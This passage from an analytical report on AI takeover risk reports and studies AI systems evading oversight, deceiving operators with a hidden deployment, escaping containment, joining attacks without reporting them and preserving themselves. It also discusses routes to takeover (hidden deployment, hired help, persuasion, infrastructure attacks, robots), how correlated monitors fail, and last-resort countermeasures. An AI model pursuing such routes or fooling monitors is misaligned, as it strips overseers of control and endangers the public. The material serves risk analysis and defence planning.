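| Karnofsky's, for about 2036 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Grok 4's training, Karnofsky's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 159,000 |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹² | 5.3 million |
| A 10²⁶ FLOP model, GPT-5's running cost | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹² | 1.1 million |

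Even the lower running cost may be an underestimate, because models often use more tokens than a person would. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That is 3 to 33 times the human rate, and it would cut the 5.3 million copies to between 160,000 and 1.6 million.

By this measure the population is still far smaller than Karnofsky's, mainly because Grok 4's training run was 2,000 times smaller than the one he imagined. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in less than five years, but *Counting AGIs*, which accounts for limits on electricity, projects that training runs won't reach 10³⁰ FLOP until 2034.

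A single training run is now a poor guide to how many copies of a model a company could run, because companies have far more chips than one run uses. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used for running models could do the work of about 7 million people on tasks that models can do. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only about 100,000.

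The estimate of 7 million workers is equivalent to about 15 per H100, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five leading American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 15 workers per chip, that would be about 90 million workers if the companies stopped all training and research.

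The capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that it grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. So a population the size of Karnofsky's could exist well before 2036, though its agents would not yet match people at everything.

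However, those agents would belong to rival companies, and most would be busy with customers' work. Karnofsky responds to the objection that many AI systems would balance one another by arguing that only the totals matter if the systems cooperate against people. That is true, but the argument depends almost entirely on their cooperation. A rogue system that controlled 1% of 90 million agents would have 900,000 workers, while the other 99% might be helping to look for it.

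### Somewhere safe from shutdown

Karnofsky compares the AI systems to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The comparison conveys how numerous the AI systems could be but leaves out their greatest weakness. They run in buildings that people own, guard and supply with power, so people could switch them off.

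He knows this, and argues that the systems would first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without interference. Karnofsky suggests several ways to get one:

- Human allies could rent or buy it, so that on paper it belonged to people.
- The systems could stay on a company's own servers and fake the signs that they were doing their jobs.
- If they already operated large numbers of military drones, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

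The headquarters would then grow until an attack on it no longer seemed worth the losses, which is how many small countries stay safe today. Its true purpose might remain unclear for a long time. Karnofsky also considers a world that allows human-level AI to run on only a small share of its chips. He thinks this would be in many ways even more dangerous, because a single escaped system could make many copies of itself and would face little competition for computing power.

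Deception on company servers is the best supported of these ideas, since METR found that a small hidden deployment was plausible, though a large one was not. The others require people to cooperate or to have already handed over weapons. A headquarters with its own factories would also need ore, chips, spare parts and electricity, which small countries get through trade.

### Money and hired help

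An AI with money could pay people to do what it can't do itself. Karnofsky expects AI systems to earn money by trading in financial markets and developing valuable technology. Hired workers wouldn't need to share the AI's aims or even know their employer was an AI. A landlord, a courier and an electrician could each do an ordinary job without knowing what their combined work was for.

A self-replicating system that earned $100 million a year, the largest income considered above, could pay 2,000 people $50,000 each if it spent nothing on chips. An organisation of that size could fit out a data centre or do serious damage, but it couldn't run a country. No AI has yet shown that it can earn anything close to that much without help.

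An AI would also be vulnerable because it can't own property under current law. A warehouse that an ally bought for it would belong to the ally, who could sell it, demand more money or go to the police. Criminal organisations have the same problem and control it with threats that their own people can carry out. An AI could also make threats, but it would have to hire people to act on them.

### Persuading people

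An AI that could persuade people to help it would need less money. The findings of two large studies from 2026 appear to conflict on how well AI persuades.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

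| Human persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Its advantage seems to come from volume, since it normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation and about 12 under these limits. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were poor at telling when a persuader was making things up.

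In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had spent years collecting money for the charity increased giving by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the normal chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

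Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economics, and 40% of participants never encountered it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the chatbot's limited effect, because people whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the normal version and were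 less willing to keep using it.

The two results are compatible, because the open conversation in the second study reproduced the strong effect of the first. AI is very persuasive when someone deliberately discusses a subject with it, and much less persuasive when it has to be inconspicuous. Even the strong effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

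This makes it unlikely that a rogue AI could secretly win over a whole population through everyday chats. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency already has access to this technology, and finds no evidence that it is persuading people outside studies. But a takeover might depend on a few officials, executives or technicians rather than public opinion, and an AI could choose whom to approach and talk to them for months.

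Neither study shows whether that would work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They had already objected to tests in which the only cost was a small gift to charity, which many people make anyway. People's willingness to give up part of a £1 bonus is weak evidence of whether an engineer would betray an employer.

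An AI could make up for a low success rate by asking many people for help, but this would make its plans harder to keep secret. Suppose it asked a million people for help with something suspicious and one in 10,000 agreed. It would gain 100 helpers, but if only one in 1,000 of those who refused reported the request, the authorities would receive about 1,000 reports. A careful AI would approach fewer people, or ask for things that seemed harmless.

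A misaligned AI could also offer people something they want, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027* by giving the government good advice. Following that advice is in the government's interest, at least for a while, so the AI doesn't need unusual powers of persuasion.

### Attacking what people depend on

Electricity, water, hospitals and payments all rely on computers, so a rogue AI could try to disable them or threaten to. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) explains why such attacks have achieved less than people expected. Theorists and officials have long described cyber weapons as strategic, meaning capable of broad and lasting effects, but states have almost always used them for narrower purposes. Attackers have struggled to predict an operation's effects, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to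 assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks.

In December 2015, a cyberattack on Ukraine's electricity companies cut off power to about 225,000 customers, but crews went to the substations and switched it back on by hand within about six hours.

Sulmeyer expects AI agents to make strategic attacks considerably more feasible, mainly by easing the shortage of experts. This matters even more for a rogue AI, which could do the experts' work itself. It would also be free of the secrecy rules that divide a government's knowledge among people with different clearances.

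The physical effects of an attack would probably still be hard to predict. Nobody can rehearse an attack on a whole country's real electricity grid, and real networks contain old equipment and undocumented repairs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, even though they had read the paper describing their own test, and they could be wrong about far more in a power grid.

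There is little sign so far that more capable models have made ordinary life less secure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a survey of individuals would miss a quiet intrusion into a power company.

A successful attack would still not give an AI control, and an AI that caused a national blackout might cut off power to its own data centres. It could instead threaten to attack unless people obeyed. Threats can let a weaker side influence a stronger one, but the AI would have to keep its access while engineers searched for it, and each demonstration of what it could do would show them where to look.

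More automation could make it much easier for a rogue AI to control physical equipment. The Ukrainian crews could restore power because the switches still worked by hand and someone knew how to use them. A utility that removed its manual controls and dismissed the staff who understood them would lose this protection.

### Robots

Robots would remove a rogue AI's need for human help. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, self-sufficient AI "all depends on humanoid robots". Without robots or something like them, a rogue AI would depend on workers who could strike, sabotage machines or leave.

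Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could operate robots remotely, or help unsuspecting people manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden means of taking control of them. Hijacking existing robots would be much faster than building an industry in secret. But people would first have to build them in large numbers, so the pace of ordinary manufacturing would limit how soon a takeover could happen.

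In the *AI 2027* scenario, factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, they would take more than eight years to make 100 million robots, equal to only 2% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. If output doubled every year, it would take about two years and nine months. A robot that worked day and night might replace several people, and an AI that didn't care about people would need to keep only part of the economy going. But it would still need years to build enough robots, unless it could invent something much better.

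The robots would also need spare parts, chips and electricity, so they would have to keep the whole supply chain running. A robot army that could win a battle but not make its own replacement parts would eventually stop working, like the rogue tanks that run out of fuel.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) whether an AI could cause a more extreme outcome, human extinction, through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to find one that would refute it.

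They found that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. Nuclear war seemed the least likely of the three to kill everyone. But they could not rule extinction out. They concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control over important physical systems through the computers that run them
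3. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection

They also expected that such a threat would usually take a long time to unfold, which would give people a chance to respond.

The first requirement seems too strict if it means that the AI must want people dead. In MIRI's scenario, an indifferent superintelligence kills everyone as a side effect of industrial growth. But such an AI would need the third ability even more, because it would have to run the industry by itself. The study's main reassurance, that extinction is hard to cause, applies only partly to a takeover, which could succeed with most people still alive.

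### Is intelligence power?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but are far more powerful because of their tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, a very intelligent system without access to those things would be weak, and the practical task is to limit what AI systems can access rather than how well they think. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which would leave time to set these limits.

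This objection is strong against any scenario in which superior intelligence leads directly to control of the world. It is weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, in which large numbers of AI workers gain power as people do, by earning money, building things and cooperating. The objection also depends on people withholding access. Under intense competition, AI companies gave agents access to their code and research clusters within a few years. Electricity companies and armies may be more cautious, but the AI developers were the people best informed about the risks.

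Writers who think a modest advantage can be enough to take control often cite historical conquests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a 2020 essay that the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century are precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. As well as better weapons, both men had experience of earlier conquests and were willing to seize a ruler and govern through him.

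The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas show that a small force can defeat a vast society without being more intelligent than its members, but also that it needs a lot of help. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought beside him, and smallpox had devastated the city. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, and an Inca state still held out in the mountains until 1572. An AI could exploit human rivalries in the same way, as the AI systems in *AI 2027* do with the United States and China. In the stories of Sable and U3, engineered diseases weaken humanity as smallpox weakened the Aztecs.

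The comparison has other weaknesses. The Spaniards had bodies, could eat local food and could call for reinforcements from across the ocean. The Aztecs and Incas had never met such people, whereas developers build AI systems, test them and can often read their reasoning. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. Others failed, such as Pánfilo de Narváez's 1528 march into Florida, which only four of about 300 men survived.

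The British East India Company is a closer match for the slow scenarios. It came to India to trade, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century had an army of about 200,000, most of them Indian soldiers paid from Indian taxes. It conquered much of the country using the country's own people and money, and a rogue AI without robots would have to do the same. In 1857 a large part of that army mutinied. The Company's rule survived only because the British state sent troops, and the state then took over India. A rogue AI would have no state to send troops if its hired soldiers turned on it.

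## Could people or other AI systems take control back?

Every severe scenario assumes that people fail to stop the AI in time. Their chances of stopping it depend largely on how early they start. A company that notices a misaligned agent on its own machines can switch it off, but a rogue AI with copies all over the world would be far harder to remove. Very few researchers have studied what a government could still do at that point.

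### Three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers behind the extinction study, examines this worst case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global effect.

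The most destructive is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead that explodes in space sends out a pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground, which can destroy the electronics attached to them. Vermeer argues that this would make sense only if four things were true:

1. **The pulse disables the AI's computers.** Buildings weaken it. Metal siding without windows reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody can learn the real effect without setting off a pulse.
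2. **There are enough warheads.** One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.
3. **The AI suffers more than people do.** The pulse could cripple power grids and communications, which people would need in order to fight whatever survived.
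4. **No other nuclear power retaliates.** Unless other governments had agreed beforehand, the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

The third condition looks especially hard to meet. Power lines are more exposed to the pulse than servers inside a well-built data centre, so hospitals and water pumps might lose electricity while the AI ran on backup power.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent. The aim would be to stop the AI from copying itself and to cut its copies off from one another. The government could try to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all the largest network operators at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. Disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses is more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central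 servers are based in the United States and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would still work for about a day. The AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection could not be done quickly enough to help. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt payments, traffic control, public safety and the equipment that runs water and power systems. After a shutdown had contained the AI, people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

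The third option is to send specialised AI after the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermin might be hard to remove afterwards, and if they had a built-in kill switch, the rogue AI could use it to destroy them. A hunter/killer would probably need a lot of independence to keep up with its target, and people might then lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative.

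Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, even in combination, and that prevention and advance planning matter more. That seems right for the case he describes, but he deliberately chose the hardest one. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets. A rogue population that depended on specialised chips in large data centres would be easier to shut down than the one he imagines. People would have less of this advantage if small models became capable enough, or if the AI had its own power stations and robots to run them.

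### An attack with no known author

Officials also have to work out what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that puts players in this position. The exercise was run four times, starting in spring 2025. Players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

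In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they don't communicate with anyone.

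In the first turn, the players' advice depended mostly on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks everywhere as fast as possible | Essential partner |

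The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week about who is responsible could ruin the response in the second. A rogue AI would have good reason to encourage that mistake, as U3 does in Clymer's story when it uses false intelligence to start a war.

The real attack on Hugging Face shows how slow attribution can be. After Hugging Face announced the break-in, five days passed before the public learned whose AI agents were responsible, even though the agents had made little effort to hide from people. If a rogue AI had already corrupted its developer's records, outsiders might have waited much longer.

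The players used the term "no-regret" options for measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The players lacked the means for most other measures. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest machines, but they didn't know which were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Most of these machines belong to private companies, and many come from abroad. The players also had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, because most experts work for AI companies. They wanted communications that the agents couldn't have compromised, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a channel to Beijing that both sides had set up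 before the crisis.

The players had no good way to counterattack either. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, criticised the pulse option in his own paper a month later. In two runs, players also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others warned that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

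The exercise is more useful for showing what experienced people looked for and couldn't find than for testing whether a real government would lose, because the researchers decided in advance that the agents would spread worldwide within a week, and the players had no time to prepare. Other governments have begun similar rehearsals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

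### Warning signs and emergency plans

The players of Robot Insurgency wanted a plan written before the crisis. Such a plan needs a trigger, but Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when an incident should set off an emergency response. Governments and companies did not agree on which abilities were dangerous or which warning signs were best. Early warning depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, which independent evaluators rarely checked.

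Somani and colleagues, also at RAND, recommend that governments agree on a definition, track large computing resources, consider making companies report incidents, and protect employees who raise the alarm. They add that developers should decide in advance who must be told what, and practise the procedure. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a response plan for containing and then neutralising the system, and separate work on institutions and infrastructure to limit the damage if the response fails.

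The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed a scale for deciding when to act. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven behaviours to watch for:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal
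- gradually drifting away from the behaviour that developers intended

The level of warning depends on where these behaviours appear and how often:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours, even in research |
| 1 | Some of them, but only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same behaviour |
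| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more behaviours in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, and people are suffering harm on a large scale |

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) says the scale is meant to help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene. It was first tested in the summer of 2026. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on 6 August, IST rated the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at Level 2. But it also found three of the seven behaviours in a single case, Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code in a public project. On a natural reading of the February criteria, two behaviours in one system are enough for Level 3. An official who had tied an emergency plan to Level 3 would not have known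 whether to start it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that people may have too little time to respond. By Level 4, the dangerous systems may already be in wide use, and at the highest levels they may act too quickly for people to intervene. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence might therefore get it too late to act on it.

In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, suggests that a council with access to secret information could help the government act on ambiguous evidence. The council would regularly ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signals was, and what the government should do immediately if it were true. This would not need a new agency or a new law. The approach would suit the early stages of a loss of control better than a scale based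 on accumulated incidents. It would also produce false alarms, and officials might start to ignore the council if each one led to an expensive shutdown.

### Would other AI systems defend people?

People might not have to react at machine speed themselves, because other AI systems could do it for them. If one AI system went rogue, most of the others could still be working for companies and governments, and some would be at least as capable as the rogue one. The defenders would probably have better resources too. As Vermeer points out, a rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines and fight for each one, while a defending AI could use whole data centres openly. The defending AI could also work with the owners of computer systems to fix weaknesses before an attack.

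In every run of Robot Insurgency, some players argued that people would need AI to defend themselves against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Dubber and Lazar also recommend defensive AI, along with backups that don't depend on computers. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop one that obeyed a terrorist, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. These defences would work even against models that anyone can download, which safeguards inside a developer's own buildings can't stop. A government could also use them without first working out who was behind an attack.

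Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July intrusion, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. By contrast, at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. But Hugging Face is an AI company with unusual expertise, and its defences caught the agents only after they had got in. Its reconstruction of the attack lists about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. The case shows that AI can help to catch intruders that are fast but conspicuous, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could help to catch one that has spent months preparing to avoid detection.

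More troublingly, the defenders may share the rogue system's flaw. Suppose a company uses three AI monitors, each with a 20% chance of missing an attack. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If there is also a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all of them miss it, the figure rises to about 5.8%, and adding more monitors cannot bring it below 5%. Monitors could share a flaw because copies of one model have the same weights, and models from different companies learn from similar text by similar methods. A developer that uses its newest model to guard other copies of that model gets much less protection than it would from the same number of independent guards.

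Using different models would help. In *AI 2027*, the older Agent-3 finds evidence against Agent-4. An older model may be easier to trust because people have had longer to study it, but it may also be easier to fool.

AI defenders might also notice an attack and join it. Hundreds of the July agents joined the attack, and METR found none that told a human. They were copies of just two models, but in AISI's tests GPT-5.6 Sol also used an access token that another developer's agent had left behind. The model was exploiting an opportunity, not cooperating with the other agent, and agents assigned to guard a network would have different instructions from agents trying to pass a test. Still, being built by a different company doesn't guarantee that a system will report another system's misconduct.

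But misaligned systems might not side with one another. Systems with different goals would compete for the same chips. A system that sought influence could gain people's trust by exposing a rival, much as Christiano's influence-seekers do well by seeming harmless. Conspiring would be most attractive when the systems were confident of winning and could rely on one another to share the gains. Until then, a rogue AI would take a serious risk each time it approached a potential ally. This gives people a reason to reward AI systems for reporting others and to restrict communication between the AI systems they use for defense.

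Even AI defenders that stay loyal could be too weak to stop an attack. A company might build a dangerous model months before anyone else had one as capable, and the models guarding other companies' networks would then be weaker than the attacker. Defenders also need permission to act. A utility might let an AI raise an alarm but not disconnect a power station, because disconnecting it by mistake could cause a blackout. The attacker would have no such restriction. This defence therefore looks most promising where several developers have similarly capable models and the owners of important systems have decided in advance what their AI may shut down.

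### What was in place by December 2026

People may detect a breach but fail to stop it quickly, as happened at OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, an internal research model found a gap in the filter meant to restrict its internet access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The company paused training of its most powerful models. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that in October the company announced it would no longer let such models reach the internet during training.

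OpenAI now has a central system for halting models, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, including training, testing and data processing. Once someone decides to stop a job, the output ends within 35 seconds. The system is also designed to stop the models if it goes down, so an agent couldn't keep running simply by crashing it.

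At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, a system could take one or two more actions in 35 seconds, about 40 in the 15 minutes before the September alert, and about 400 in the two and a half hours after it. A quick halt is therefore a real improvement, but it begins only when someone decides to intervene. A faster switch would have made no difference in June, because OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board and let the run continue.

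The system's reach is also limited to OpenAI's research computers, so it couldn't stop a copy of the weights running on someone else's machines. A hidden deployment inside the company would have to avoid its tracking or disable it without triggering the automatic stop. Both would be difficult, but the July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and it isn't known how well the new system would resist an intruder with that kind of access.

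Governments had mostly concentrated on making companies assess the danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice they can follow to comply lists loss of control as one of those risks. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term also appears in a California law and in a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill defines the term very broadly, to include any AI system that behaves unpredictably in ways harmful to humanity.

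OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company plans to meet the European and Californian rules. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used only inside the company, where the concern is that they might evade oversight. That partly closes the gap left by laws that take effect only when a model reaches the public. But an assessment does not give a government a way to shut down machines it doesn't own. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a way to do this and did not have one.

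## How likely is such a takeover, and how good are the estimates?

People estimate the chance of an AI takeover in three main ways. Some break the scenario into premises and multiply the probabilities. Others survey AI experts or forecasters with a good record on other subjects. The estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, partly because the questions differ. Many of the best-known figures are for human extinction caused by AI in any way, which can include people using AI as a weapon.

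### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked how likely misaligned AI was to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He estimated the probability of each premise in his argument, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands what power over people would bring it, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
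| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
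| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The resulting estimate of about 5% covers only takeover. It excludes misuse and includes cases where people permanently lose power, whether or not anyone dies.

The two 40% estimates lower the result the most. Carlsmith thought developers might be able to train most unwanted power-seeking out of their systems, and that tests would expose many of the remaining problems. He also thought $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was still very far from the loss of everything. Serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build less nuclear power.

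Lowering only these two figures from 80% each to 10% each cuts the result by a factor of 64, from 21% to 0.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies compete to sell agents that plan over many steps, and AI has outperformed champion debaters at persuasion, one of the tasks Carlsmith had in mind. Treating both premises as certain and keeping his other figures gives an overall probability of 9.9%.

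### Dung's shorter argument

Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends a much bolder conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It rests on four main premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, they will, because of competition and the difficulty of coordinating.
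3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many groups may try.
4. Some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals.

Dung calls an AI "capable" of something if it would succeed whenever it tried, so the conclusion follows directly from the four premises. He invites readers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. A reader who gives each one 90%, assuming that the earlier ones hold, gets a 66% chance that all four are true. At 70% each, the chance is 24%.

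The definition of "capable" also changes which premise covers human resistance. Carlsmith gives only a 40% probability to a separate premise that a disaster would grow into a complete loss of power. In Dung's version, a reader who expects people to shut the AI down in time has to reject the first premise, which looks like a claim about engineering. A reader could easily accept that premise because AI is improving quickly, without noticing that it also implies that people would fail to stop the AI. The fourth premise depends on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's objection that few agents may pursue power that far also applies to it.

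### Does multiplying premises mislead?

Yudkowsky has criticised calculations like Carlsmith's for what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each additional premise tends to lower the final probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get more than 53% from six premises, or more than 28% from 12, even if every premise is obviously true.

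When estimating a later premise, people may also fail to fully assume that the earlier ones are true. Suppose two premises each look 50% likely on their own, but the second would be 90% likely if the first were true. The chance of both is 45%, but someone who ignores the connection will say 25%. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. He adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, and would raise his result by a percentage point or two for that reason.

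As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplying them again gives about 5%, but this is weak reassurance because he deliberately made the two versions consistent. His better reply is that a single overall guess can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to go wrong.

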